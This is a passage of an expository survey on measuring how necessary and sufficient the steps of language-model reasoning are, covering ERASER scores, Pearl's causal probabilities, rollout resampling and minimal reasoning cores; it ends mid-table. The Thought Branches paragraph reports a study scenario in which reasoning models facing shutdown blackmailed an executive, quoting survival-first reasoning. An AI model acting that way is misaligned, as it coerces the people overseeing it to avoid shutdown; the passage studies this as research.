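# Necessity and sufficiency as measures of the quality of model-generated rationales

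## What does it mean for a rationale to be necessary or sufficient?

Language models often write out a line of reasoning along with an answer, and this text is called a rationale. It usually consists of steps, each a sentence, a paragraph or a numbered check, and in a long rationale many of the steps may have no effect on the answer. Researchers evaluate the steps by their necessity and sufficiency. Necessity is the degree to which the answer depends on the individual steps, so that removing or replacing one changes it. Sufficiency is the degree to which the steps, or a small selection of them, lead to the answer on their own. Both terms come from logic, but here researchers measure them experimentally by deleting text, running a model again and recording what happens to the answer.

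Wang, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Are Rationales Necessary and Sufficient?*, trained small models to judge whether news items are real or fake. In one example, a model checks an article about coral bleaching that quotes Derek Manzello, head of the US Coral Reef Watch program. The model first confirms that Manzello exists and ran the program. In another step, it matches a quotation about climate change to his public statements. After more checks, it summarizes that it found nothing exaggerated or invented, then answers "real". To test whether the first step mattered, one would delete it, give the article and the remaining steps to a model called the scorer, and see whether the answer is still "real" and with what probability. The scorer may be the model that wrote the rationale or a different one, and the choice matters because one model may need a hint that another doesn't. A step is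 redundant if removing it changes neither the answer nor the scorer's confidence, and harmful if removing it raises that confidence.

The coral case also shows that people might mean many things by a good rationale. One is that its steps are correct. Here the model reaches the right verdict even though not all of its steps are correct. It dates Manzello's statement to the bleaching of 2016–2017, but the article describes 2017 as the year of an earlier record.

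Another is that the text convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call this plausibility and separate it from faithfulness, the degree to which a rationale reflects what actually produced the model's answer. They worry that a judge who sees a model predict that a defendant will reoffend, and reads a persuasive explanation, will take it for the model's real grounds. They add that human readers cannot rate faithfulness, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Faithfulness is also separate from correctness. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes Camburu, who warns, in defining faithfulness, against confusing a faithful explanation with a sound argument for the right answer. If a model's grounds were bad, a faithful explanation would report those bad grounds.

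Necessity and sufficiency most directly measure whether a rationale gives adequate support without including anything unneeded. A rationale could do well on both and still contain a falsehood or omit the cue that actually influenced the model. Researchers nonetheless first used the two measures to test faithfulness, in a setting where the model did not write the rationale itself.

### Rationales as excerpts

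*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) treats a rationale as a few words selected from the input. If a model predicts five stars for a beer's appearance, the rationale should be a phrase from the review such as "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". Lei et al. trained two networks together, a generator that selects words and an encoder that predicts the rating from those words alone. The training loss combined the error in the rating with penalties for each word selected and each break in the selection, so the excerpt had to be sufficient to predict the rating, short and reasonably continuous. In their test, about 96% of the words selected for appearance were in sentences about appearance, compared with 81% for a model that selected words by attention weight.

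That training objective does not depend on the words the generator leaves out, and *Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) showed what can go wrong. Suppose the generator picks the first word of every negative review and the last word of every positive one. The encoder can then predict the label perfectly from the word's position. The one-word excerpt is fully sufficient but explains nothing. Something similar happened in the paper's experiments, where one version of the system selected a full stop, "looks", "no" and "no" from a review that compared a beer to swamp water.

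To fix this, they added a condition called comprehensiveness, which requires the leftover text to be clearly worse than the excerpt for predicting the label. Formally, H(Y | rest) ≥ H(Y | excerpt) + h, where H is the remaining uncertainty about the label Y and h is a fixed margin. They enforced it by adding a third network to predict the label from the leftover text and training the generator to make those predictions fail. With this change, the swamp-water excerpt became "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing". They also kept a limit on length, because the complete review is always sufficient.

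DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, turned these conditions into scores. ERASER is a benchmark of seven text datasets, among them film reviews, clinical trial reports and fact verification, in which people have marked the passages that support each label. Write m(x) for the probability that a model gives to its predicted answer on the full input x, and r for the excerpt. Then:

comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

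sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone)

The first is the confidence lost when the excerpt goes, the second the confidence lost when only the excerpt stays. Take a multiple-choice question to which the model answers "forest", with made-up probabilities for two candidate excerpts:

| | Full question | Excerpt deleted | Excerpt only | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Good excerpt | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.85 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
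| Poor excerpt | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.02 | 0.50 |

The good excerpt has the *low* sufficiency score because the ERASER score measures how far an excerpt falls short of the whole text, and zero means that the excerpt does as well as the whole text. Real results follow the same pattern. On film reviews, words ranked by LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of many small changes to the input, had a sufficiency of 0.093, compared with 0.330 for words in random order. Comprehensiveness was 0.187, compared with 0.058. These figures are averages over several excerpt lengths, from the top 1% of words to the top 50%. Either score can be negative. A negative comprehensiveness means that the model became more confident when the supposed evidence was removed.

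The results on film reviews also support the distinction between convincing and faithful rationales. Attention weights agreed better than LIME with the words people had marked (0.417 against 0.280 on a measure of ranking quality), but deleting the words that attention ranked highest reduced the model's confidence less than deleting LIME's top-ranked words (0.129 against 0.187).

Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020), in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*, treat comprehensiveness and necessity as the same thing. They subtract the sufficiency loss from 1 so that higher is better, which gives the good excerpt in the table a score of 0.95. They also found a rationale that was sufficient but not necessary. An annotator had marked one personal attack in a Wikipedia comment and overlooked a second. The marked words scored 1.0 for sufficiency and 0.001 for comprehensiveness, meaning that they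 were enough to produce the model's prediction but removing them barely changed it. Carton and colleagues also introduced rescaled forms of both scores, which are still used, for instance on human-rights judgments in *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026).

Neither ERASER formula has a term for length, so selecting the entire input would give a perfect sufficiency of zero and about as much comprehensiveness as the model allows. DeYoung and colleagues prevent this by fixing the number of words for each dataset at the average length of the human excerpts. Comprehensiveness therefore measures the excerpt as a whole, which may include many words that don't affect the prediction. The kind of necessity that matters for written reasoning is stricter because it applies to each step individually.

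### When the model writes the text itself

Written rationales, which *REV* (2022) and others call free-text rationales, can add information that the input doesn't contain, while an excerpt can only repeat what is already there. The tests of necessity and sufficiency therefore have to work differently for free-text rationales.

When a model is tested on whether it can predict the answer from a rationale, it should also see the question. One commonsense dataset asks what people are trying to do while eating a hamburger with friends, and offers the choices "have fun", "tasty" and "indigestion". The human-written rationale is that a hamburger with friends usually indicates a good time. That sentence was written to be read with the question, and a model that sees only the sentence and the three choices has a different and odder task. In *Measuring Association Between Labels and Free-Text Rationales*,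 Wiegreffe, Marasović and Smith (2020) compared a model trained on rationales alone with one trained on rationales plus questions. Adding the question raised accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4% on one version of this dataset and from 68.6% to 80.8% on the other. The gain was only about one percentage point on a dataset whose annotators were told to write self-contained rationales.

Methods for scoring written steps therefore usually show the scorer the question along with the rationale, so "sufficient" means sufficient given the question. If the scorer can answer from the question alone, even an irrelevant rationale will look sufficient. Checking for this requires a no-rationale baseline, which is the scorer's performance on the question alone. Nikankin, Tutek and colleagues (2026) apply a check of this kind in *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*, keeping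 a mathematics problem only if the model gets it wrong without reasoning in at least four of five attempts.

Unlike the words of a beer review, reasoning steps also build on one another. If step five restates a number that step four derived, deleting step four leaves the number in place, so the derivation looks redundant. In *Uncovering the Representation Geometry of Minimal Cores in Overcomplete Reasoning Traces*, Chowdhury and Manocha (2026) note that duplicate steps can each get a low necessity score even though together they support the answer. They make no claims about the model's internal computation; deleting written steps shows only how the text works when a model receives it as context. Instead of deleting a step, one can replace it and let a model continue from there. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2025) do this in *Causal Sufficiency and Necessity Improves Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*,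 using probabilities of necessity and sufficiency adapted from the causal theorist Judea Pearl.

The rationale may also state the answer outright. The coral rationale ends with the word "real", which a scorer can copy without using any of the checks before it. Nikankin and colleagues use the term "shortcut step" for a step that yields the correct answer by itself, and remove these steps before looking for the important ones.

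A definition must also specify which answer the steps should support. Chowdhury and Manocha compare a reduced rationale with the answer that the full rationale gave, whether right or wrong. A stricter variant requires the probability distribution over answers to stay nearly the same. Yu and colleagues and Nikankin and colleagues require the correct answer. A rationale that reliably leads to a mistake is therefore sufficient by the first standard but insufficient by the correct-answer standard. Jacovi and Goldberg's advice favours using the model's own answer when the goal is faithfulness, because an explanation of a wrong prediction should be as testable as any other. The correct answer is the more natural target when the goal is to identify sound reasoning.

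### One word for three measurements

With excerpts there was one thing to keep, the excerpt. A rationale made of steps offers more options, and the literature uses the word "sufficiency" for at least three of them. Yu and colleagues illustrate their criteria with the task of computing 99² + 99 + 1 in one's head. Here is an invented rationale for it:

1. 99² + 99 is 99 × 100.
2. 99 × 100 is 9,900.
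3. Adding 1 gives 9,901.
4. Check: 99² is 9,801, and 9,801 + 100 is 9,901.

Whole-rationale sufficiency means that the complete text leads the scorer to the answer, as it does here. Subset sufficiency means that a small selection of steps does so without the rest, as steps 1 to 3 would. Single-step sufficiency means that one step is enough alone. Steps 3 and 4 each meet this standard because each contains the result, 9,901. Neither is necessary, because if either is deleted, the other still supplies the result. A minimal sufficient subset supports the answer but would no longer do so if any step were removed from it, and this rationale has more than one such subset.

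Requiring the whole rationale to be sufficient is uncontroversial. Yu and colleagues make this a precondition, looking for unnecessary steps only in chains that reach the correct answer. Views differ on how to interpret a small part of the rationale that is sufficient on its own. Nikankin and colleagues look for a short sufficient subsequence because they see it as the core of the reasoning. Chowdhury and Manocha look for much the same object but focus on the text outside it. They call a rationale "overcomplete" if it has a sufficient proper subset, and the smaller that subset is, the more of the text was removable.

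Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity*, count sufficiency as a fault. They write that "Faithful models show high necessity and low sufficiency", and their score is necessity multiplied by one minus sufficiency. By sufficiency they mean the share of sentences that yield the answer when shown alone. In one example, GPT-5.4 wrote five steps about a film review that reads, in full, "very, very slow". Any of the five alone gave "negative", and deleting any one changed nothing, so sufficiency was 100%, necessity 0% and the score zero. MiniMax-M2.5 wrote nine steps, with 67% sufficiency and 44% necessity, for a score of about 0.15. Five separate remarks on a three-word review could hardly avoid repeating each other, so the example is better evidence of padding than of anything deeper. Readers used to ERASER may also misread the sufficiency scale. A low number is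 good in both, but in ERASER it means that the excerpt is enough to yield the answer, while in Basu and Chakraborty it means that no single sentence is.

Much of the apparent disagreement comes from using different measurements. Nikankin and colleagues value small sufficient subsets but discard steps that suffice alone, so they agree with Basu and Chakraborty about single steps. The remaining difficulty concerns subsets of a few steps, and it appears within a single paper. Wang and colleagues write that a good rationale should contain a compact subset that can support the prediction alone, and they test this by keeping the three steps whose individual removal lowers the scorer's confidence most. But they then treat a high result as a sign that the other steps are redundant, and rate the rationale lower for it.

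## What changes if a step is replaced and the reasoning continued?

When researchers replace a step instead of deleting it, they also discard everything after it. They put a different step in its place and let a model continue from there to a new answer. Each continuation is called a rollout. In the rationale for 99² + 99 + 1, one might replace step 1, "99² + 99 is 99 × 100", with "99² is 9,801". A competent model would then add 99 and 1 and still reach 9,901, so the factoring in step 1 was convenient but not necessary. If most rollouts reached a wrong answer, the step would look necessary.

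This treats the step as a possible cause of the answer, which is why Yu and colleagues turned to Pearl's probabilities.

### Pearl's three probabilities

Let X be a possible cause and Y an outcome, each either present (1) or absent (0). Write Y₁ for the outcome that would follow if X were present and Y₀ for the outcome that would follow if X were absent. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper that dates from 2000, use three quantities that Pearl had defined a year earlier:

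- The probability of necessity is PN = P(Y₀ = 0 | X = 1, Y = 1). Among cases where both X and Y occurred, it is the chance that Y would not have occurred without X.
- The probability of sufficiency is PS = P(Y₁ = 1 | X = 0, Y = 0). Among cases where neither occurred, it is the chance that X would have brought about Y.
- The probability of necessity and sufficiency is PNS = P(Y₁ = 1, Y₀ = 0). Over all cases, it is the chance that Y would occur with X and would not occur without it.

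A lamp lights if either of two switches, A and B, is on. A is on half the time and B, independently, 60% of the time. When A is on, turning it off darkens the lamp only if B is off, so PN for A is 0.4. When the lamp is dark, both switches are off and turning A on lights it, so PS is 1. The lamp would be lit with A on and dark with A off only when B is off, so PNS is 0.4.

If the lamp is rewired so that it needs both switches, turning A off always darkens a lit lamp (PN = 1), but turning A on lights a dark one only if B is already on (PS = 0.6), and PNS is 0.6. A derivation is like this rewired lamp when two of its steps each supply a number that the answer requires. The rationale for 99² + 99 + 1 is like the lamp that needs only one switch, because it states its result in both step 3 and step 4.

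### Why experiments do not settle the joint probability

The lamp was easy because we knew the wiring. Usually we have only the results of an experiment, and each person in a drug trial either gets the drug or doesn't. Nobody can observe the same person's Y₁ and Y₀ together. Suppose that 80% of patients recover with a drug and 30% without it. Two very different populations would produce those figures:

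| | Recover only with the drug | Recover either way | Never recover | Recover only without the drug |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Population A | 50% | 30% | 20% | 0% |
| Population B | 70% | 10% | 0% | 20% |

PNS is the share in the first column. *Bounding Causal Effects and Counterfactuals* (2025) uses the name "Responder" for such a person and describes PNS as the probability that a randomly selected individual is one. The trial can't distinguish a PNS of 0.5 from one of 0.7. In general, Tian and Pearl show that experimental results restrict PNS only to a range:

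max[0, P(Y₁ = 1) − P(Y₀ = 1)] ≤ PNS ≤ min[P(Y₁ = 1), P(Y₀ = 0)]

Here the range is 0.5 to 0.7, and narrowing it requires a further assumption. The usual one is monotonicity, meaning that the cause never prevents the outcome. In the example, nobody would recover without the drug but fail to recover with it. The last column is then zero, and PNS is the difference between the two recovery rates, 0.5. If the data come from observation instead of an experiment, one can also assume exogeneity, meaning that nothing influences both who takes the drug and who recovers. *Semiparametric Efficient Inference for the Probability of Necessary and Sufficient Causation* (2024) considers a conditional independence assumption as an alternative to monotonicity, and warns that both may fail in practice.

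A rationale is monotonic if swapping in a wrong step never turns a wrong answer into a right one. I don't expect this to hold for every rationale.

A wrong number can prompt a model to recheck work it otherwise wouldn't. Yu and colleagues avoid this problem by considering only chains that already lead to the right answer.

### Scoring a step by its rollouts

Yu and colleagues apply sufficiency to the whole chain and necessity to each step. Their procedure takes a question, a chain, the correct answer and a threshold:

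1. Run the model with the full chain and compare its answer with the correct one. Continue only if they match.
2. Take the first step, cut the chain off before it, and generate a different step in its place.
3. Let a rollout model continue from there several times. The new text must differ in meaning from the original step and from what followed it.
4. Have a grading model score each altered chain.
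5. Subtract the average grade from 1. Keep the step if the result exceeds the threshold, drop it otherwise, and move on to the next step.

The subtraction in the last stage follows from the definition of PNS. Call the original chain S and the altered chain S′. Whenever S gives the right answer, S′ gives either a wrong one or a right one, so:

P(S right) = P(S right, S′ wrong) + P(S right, S′ right)

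The first term on the right-hand side is PNS. If S is certain to give the right answer, the left-hand side is 1 and the last term is P(S′ right), the success rate of the altered chains. Therefore PNS = 1 − P(S′ right). If three of ten rollouts succeed, the step scores 1 − 0.3 = 0.7 and would be kept at a threshold of, say, 0.5. If eight succeed, it scores 0.2 and would be removed. The derivation needs no separate monotonicity assumption, because a chain that is always right leaves no wrong answers for a changed step to fix.

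The certainty of S matters, though, and the procedure checks it with only one comparison. If the original chain actually gives the right answer 90% of the time and altered chains do so 30% of the time, Tian and Pearl's range for PNS is 0.6 to 0.7, and the shortcut formula gives the upper end, 0.7. The estimate is also noisy with ten rollouts, since a step with a true score of 0.5 would get 0.7 or more about one time in six. Yu and colleagues don't specify the number of rollouts or the threshold, and they list the choice of threshold among the method's open difficulties.

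The procedure differs from the definition in two further ways. First, the grading model judges coherence and logical integrity as well as the final answer, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through clumsy reasoning may count against the alternative step and make the original look more necessary. Second, the definition refers to an incorrect or corrupted step, but the prompts only tell the model to continue solving the problem, with one version adding that the next step must not match the meaning of the original. None of the prompts include an instruction to make a mistake, so in practice the score measures whether a model can reach the answer by a different next step, which is easier than recovering from an error.

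### How much text the procedure removed

Yu and colleagues tested the procedure on grade-school arithmetic (GSM8K), harder mathematics (MATH-500), a competition for strong secondary-school students (AIME) and everyday multiple-choice questions (CommonsenseQA). In some runs one model wrote the chain and also continued it. In others, a reasoning model wrote the chain and a different model did the rollouts. A selection of the results:

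| Chain written by | Rollouts by | Dataset | Average steps | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | same model | GSM8K | 8.1 → 2.0 | 90.0% → 97.0% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | same model | MATH-500 | 9.2 → 5.1 | 82.6% → 87.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | same model | CommonsenseQA | 3.7 → 3.0 | 69.7% → 74.5% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | same model | AIME | 12.5 → 12.3 | 16.7% → 23.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | same model | AIME | 120.3 → 96.9 | 25.0% → 25.0% |
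| QwQ-32B-Preview | Qwen-2.5-72B | AIME | 108.7 → 76.7 | 43.3% → 56.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3 | AIME | 157.8 → 68.3 | 79.2% → 92.6% |

Pruning removed three quarters of the steps from Qwen's chains on GSM8K but under 2% on AIME. Only chains with the right answer qualify for pruning, and five out of six of Qwen's AIME chains did not qualify. If the averages include ineligible chains, much of the difference between datasets could come from how many chains were eligible, rather than from hard problems needing nearly every step. The other AIME rows suggest this explanation, since their cuts of about 19%, 29% and 57% increase with initial accuracy.

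The accuracy gains are harder to interpret. Pruning a correct chain can at best leave it correct, so pruning alone cannot raise accuracy from 90% to 97%. In their abstract, Yu and colleagues also describe adding missing steps automatically, but the algorithm in their paper has no stage that repairs a failed chain.

Access to the correct answer could account for a gain of this size. Every rollout is another attempt at the problem, and the answer key shows which attempts worked. If a model fails on 10% of problems and further attempts succeed on seven out of ten of those, choosing the successful attempts gives 97% accuracy with no improvement in the reasoning. The published results don't make clear whether this happened. One could find out by giving an unpruned control the same number of attempts and the same answer key, or by pruning towards the model's own answer without a key. Until someone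 does, the 97% is weak evidence that shorter chains are more accurate. The reduction in length is more informative, since it shows that the model can often still reach a correct answer in far fewer steps. Yu and colleagues also use the pruned chains as examples and as fine-tuning data for new questions, which is a fairer test because the model has no answer key for those questions.

They also report that the average PNS per step rises after pruning. Removing low-scoring steps would raise the average even if the remaining steps' scores stayed the same. For example, four steps that score 0.9, 0.7, 0.1 and 0.1 have a mean of 0.45, and the first two alone have a mean of 0.8.

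### Resampling without an answer key

Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, use rollouts to find the sentences that most affect where a line of reasoning ends up, without needing to know the correct answer. For each sentence, they have the model continue 100 times from just after it and 100 times from just before it, where the model writes a new sentence in its place. They then discard rollouts in which the new sentence means much the same as the old one, based on a numerical similarity measure.

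The score is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two sets of final answers, which measures how far one set's probability distribution is from the other's. Suppose the model answers "19" in 80% of rollouts with the sentence and 30% without it, and "20" in the rest. The divergence is 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58. It would be zero if the sentence made no difference. The score is never negative, so a sentence that makes the correct answer less likely can rank as high as one that makes it more likely.

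Bogdan and colleagues had DeepSeek R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, attempt 1,000 competition mathematics problems ten times each. They picked ten problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect rationale for each. The 20 rationales averaged 144 sentences. Sentences that set out a plan, or that expressed doubt and backtracked, affected the final answer more than sentences that recalled facts or did calculations. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on the same problems.

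When the model was interrupted after each sentence and made to answer at once, calculations ranked as the most important steps instead. A plan affects the answer through later calculations, which the model can't write if it has to answer immediately. A calculation often follows predictably from the plan, so if it is removed and the model keeps reasoning, the model will probably redo it.

One problem asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first multiplies five digits by four bits to get 20, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and takes only three bits. The share of rollouts that end correctly falls from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumps at sentence 13, where the model decides to convert the number to decimal. The model later gets 419,430 and uses it to reach the correct answer, 19.

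Deleting sentence 13 would leave the later conversion and the statement "19 bits" in the text, so the sentence would probably look redundant. Replacing it removes those later sentences too and shows how often the model would have stuck with 20. The main thing replacement measures that deletion doesn't is a step's effect on what the model goes on to write.

Bogdan and colleagues also measure that effect directly, by comparing how often a later sentence appears with and without an earlier one. In a problem about counting the digits printed in a 488-page book, the sentence "Wait, that seems quite a large difference" raised the probability that the model would later decide to go through the steps again by 0.32. An earlier sentence adding up all the 4s lowered the probability of rechecking one of the counts by 0.22. The final answer was wrong, so a sentence that discourages checking could matter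 a good deal even if the answer doesn't use any calculation in it.

The evidence comes from only ten problems, and the estimates are noisy for some sentences. If the model nearly always writes the same thing at a given point, few of the 100 rollouts pass the similarity filter, and Bogdan and colleagues warn about cases where fewer than ten do. This problem affects calculations more than plans, because calculations produce different alternatives less often.

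A model may also write a different sentence and then return to the original idea a few lines later. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025), by the same two lead authors, deals with this by resampling until the idea stays out of the whole continuation and counting how many interventions that takes. In its test scenario, a model learns that it is about to be shut down and blackmails the executive responsible. Across four reasoning models, statements such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four interventions, and removing them changed the decision very little, with a divergence of roughly 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail stood out once the method checked for returning ideas, whereas all types of sentence had looked about equally important before.

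Macar and colleagues also found that the effect depends on where the replacement comes from. Handwritten sentences meant to discourage blackmail had effects close to zero on average. Sentences with similar meanings that the model itself generated at that point had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated the blackmail entirely. The handwritten sentences often read as out of place, and the model ignored them or soon overrode them. When an artificial edit has little effect, the reason may therefore be more that the edit didn't fit than that the step was unimportant.

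The main practical drawback is the amount of computation required. Writing 100 continuations from every sentence of a typical *Thought Anchors* rationale, which has about 4,200 tokens, would take about 30 million tokens. Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues propose a method that needs less computation in *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. It estimates how each unit of a rationale affects the probability of the text after it, and the number of times the model must process the text grows only in proportion to the number of units. But the method evaluates a given rationale, so it can't show what the model would have written instead.

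### Testing a step when the rest is damaged

Rollouts that keep the earlier steps intact can undervalue a step that duplicates them. If a model has already derived the correct answer, neither a good check nor a useless one changes it. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, distinguish the two kinds of check by testing each step twice, once with the preceding steps intact and once with them altered. They call the resulting measure the True Thinking Score (TTS).

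To alter a step, they add a small random offset, between −3 and 3, to its numbers. A step without numbers they delete. They then cut off everything after the step, add the words "The final result is", and record the model's probability for y*, the answer that it gave with the full rationale. With C for the original context, C′ for the altered one, s for the original step and s′ for the altered one:

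necessity = P(y* | C, s) − P(y* | C, s′)

sufficiency = P(y* | C′, s) − P(y* | C′, s′)

TTS = ½ (|necessity| + |sufficiency|)

Here are invented figures for two checking steps:

| | C, s | C, s′ | C′, s | C′, s′ | TTS |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Check that the model can use | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.305 |
| Check that the model ignores | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

The two steps are almost indistinguishable when the context is intact. Only damaging the context reveals that the model can recover the answer from one of them. Zhao and colleagues therefore criticize Yu and colleagues' procedure for never altering the steps before the one being tested. Because the score uses absolute values, a harmful step can score as high as a helpful one, as in *Thought Anchors*.

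Most steps score very low. For a 7-billion-parameter model on AIME problems, the mean score was about 0.03, and only 6.4% of steps exceeded 0.3. Zhao and colleagues call steps at or below 0.005 "decorative". On the MATH dataset, these made up nearly 60% of steps for Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% for Kimi-K2.6 (around a trillion parameters), and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B. The ranking of steps is still informative, since removing the lowest-scoring half from Nemotron3-Super-120B's rationales preserved most of its accuracy, while removing the highest-scoring steps quickly reduced it.

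Inferring from a low score that a step is decorative is less secure. The test makes the model answer immediately, a weakness that Bogdan and colleagues identified, so a plan may score low because the model has no chance to carry it out. Zhao and colleagues find that later steps score higher on average, as one would expect from such a test even if early steps were important. The edits are also artificial, and Macar and colleagues' results give some reason to worry that models disregard such edits.

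A step's effect is also hard to interpret when the question is easy. In one example, a model simplifies a trigonometric expression to cot x and then checks the result. Altering the check changed the model's confidence by less than a hundred-billionth, whether or not the earlier steps were intact. The model may not rely on the check, or it may be able to simplify the expression directly from the question, in which case no written step would have much effect. Measuring its confidence without any rationale would help distinguish these explanations.

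### Whose necessity?

The three methods differ in what they do with the text around the step:

| | What replaces the step | What happens to later steps | Which answer counts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yu and colleagues | A different step from a model | A model writes new ones | The correct one |
| Bogdan and colleagues | A different sentence from the same model | The model writes new ones | Any, compared as distributions |
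| Zhao and colleagues | The same step with changed numbers, or nothing | They are absent | The model's original one |

In the two methods with rollouts, the score depends heavily on the model that continues the reasoning. If the first step of a chain is replaced, the model has only the question and a different opening, so it succeeds about as often as it normally does on that question. The same step in the same argument therefore scores about 0.05 with a model that solves the problem 95% of the time, but about 0.6 with one that solves it 40% of the time. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves 25% to 75% of the time, which leaves room for a sentence to raise or lower the success rate.

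This complicates the results Yu and colleagues obtained with a separate rollout model. QwQ-32B-Preview's chains for GSM8K shrank from 23.9 steps to 3.0 when Qwen-2.5-72B did the rollouts. Qwen solves 90% of these problems by itself, so it doesn't need most of what QwQ wrote. QwQ itself, a smaller model, or a person learning arithmetic might need more of it.

Deletion results depend on the scorer too, but the scorer has to work with the text that remains. If a chain begins "let x be the number of apples", deleting that line may make the rest hard to follow, so the line will look necessary. A rollout model writes a new continuation, so it can call the number n or avoid algebra altogether, and the line will look unnecessary. Both results are correct, because the original text relies on the line but the problem can be solved without it.

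## How few steps are enough to reach the answer?

Deleting one step at a time can make almost an entire rationale look redundant. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?*, Zhai, Yan and colleagues (2026) individually deleted 8,507 steps that four reasoning models wrote for competition mathematics problems, and only 80 of the deletions (0.9%) changed the answer. Nikankin and colleagues also found that deleting, paraphrasing or blanking out a single step rarely mattered. But deleting several of these steps together may still change the answer, for instance when two of them supply the same number.

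Finding out how many steps can be removed together requires testing subsets of steps, and a 50-step rationale has about a quadrillion subsets. Wang and colleagues avoid this search by always keeping the three steps that contribute most. Nikankin and colleagues let the number vary. They delete steps one after another, checking after each deletion that the rest still leads to the correct answer.

We can try this on an invented rationale for the following problem. A garden measures 27 by 34 metres and has a path 2 metres wide just inside its edge. What is the area of the path?

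1. I need the area of the path, not of the whole garden.
2. The garden is 27 × 34 = 918 square metres.
3. The path is 2 metres wide, so the lawn inside it is 25 by 32.
4. Wait, the path takes 2 metres from both ends, not just one.
5. So the lawn is 23 by 30.
6. The lawn is 23 × 30 = 690 square metres.
7. The path is 918 − 690 = 228 square metres.
8. To check, the two long strips of path come to 2 × 2 × 34 = 136.
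9. The two short strips come to 2 × 2 × 23 = 92.
10. 136 + 92 = 228, which matches.

Suppose the scorer can do one addition or subtraction, but no multiplication, when it has to answer at once. It can't answer from the question alone. Steps 2 and 6 together are enough, and so are steps 8 and 9. Steps 7 and 10 are each enough alone because both contain 228.

### Sufficiency and attainability

Nikankin and colleagues measure a subset's sufficiency by giving the question and the subset to the model that wrote the rationale, adding a phrase such as "So the answer is", and sampling five completions. Sufficiency is the share of completions that are correct, and a subset passes if at least four of the five are correct.

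By this test alone, the best possible subset would be "The answer is 228". It is very short and the model only has to copy the number, but it explains nothing about where 228 comes from. A subset must therefore also have high attainability, which measures how likely the model would be to write that text itself after reading the question. The calculation uses perplexity (PPL), a measure of how much a text surprises a model. A perplexity of 4 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among four equally likely ones. With all perplexities measured after the question:

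attainability = 1 − [PPL(subset) − PPL(full rationale)] / [PPL(bare answer) − PPL(full rationale)]

The full rationale has an attainability of 1 and the bare answer has an attainability of 0. If their perplexities in the garden example are 1.5 and 21.5, and steps 2 and 6 together have a perplexity of 3.5, then those two steps have an attainability of 1 − 2/20 = 0.9, which is above the required 0.8. On MATH-500, thresholds of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.9 gave subsets of similar size, and only 0.99 made them clearly larger.

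Perplexity is an average over tokens, so a longer text can state the answer and still have high attainability. A statement such as "so the path is 228 square metres" is also easy to predict after several lines of working. Nikankin and colleagues remove such statements separately.

### From the full rationale to a core

The search covered five reasoning models and two sets of mathematics problems, MATH-500 and the much larger HARP. It included only problems that the model being tested usually got wrong without reasoning.

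Next they removed shortcut steps, which either pass the sufficiency test alone or state the answer in one of several recognizable forms. In the garden example, these are steps 7 and 10. The search continued only if the remaining steps still led to the answer, and many rationales failed this check. DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-7B correctly solved 2,808 HARP problems for which it needed to reason, but only 938 of its rationales still led to the answer without their shortcut steps. For GPT-OSS-20B, 2,430 of 3,578 did.

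One reason may be that the rule also applies to steps that contribute to the solution. In one HARP problem, a boy needs another $400 for a bicycle and earns $16 a week. The line "16w = 400" leaves only a division, so a model might get the answer from that line alone. The reported subset sizes therefore describe only rationales that are still enough to reach the answer without such lines. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on HARP, these are a third of the eligible rationales.

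The search then cuts the rationale back to its shortest sufficient prefix, the shortest run of steps from the beginning that passes both tests. In the garden example, this is steps 1 to 6. The cut removes steps 8 and 9, which give a second way to reach the answer. On average, the prefixes contained between 34% and 64% of the steps, depending on the model and dataset.

The search then shortens the prefix by greedy deletion. It always keeps the last step and tries to delete the others one at a time, starting with the lowest-ranked. If the remaining text passes both tests, the deletion stands. Otherwise, the search restores the step and moves it to the end of the queue to try again later. The search ends when a full pass through the queue deletes nothing. In the garden example, it deletes steps 1, 3, 4 and 5, leaving steps 2 and 6 as the core.

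Nikankin and colleagues compared three ways to choose the order:

- **Activations.** A gradient calculation inside the model estimates how much a small change to one step would alter the probability of each later step. The search first drops steps with little direct or indirect influence on the end of the prefix, then ranks the rest by their average influence on what follows.
- **Outside model.** Gemini 2.5 Pro reads the question and the prefix, lists the steps that contribute nothing, and ranks the others by importance.
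- **Random.** Every step in the prefix is a candidate, in arbitrary order.

The average size of the core, as a percentage of the prefix, was:

| Dataset | Order | GPT-OSS-20B | R1-Distill 1.5B | R1-Distill 7B | R1-Distill 14B | Olmo-3-7B-Think |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HARP | Activations | 23.0 | 26.4 | 27.0 | 28.1 | 26.3 |
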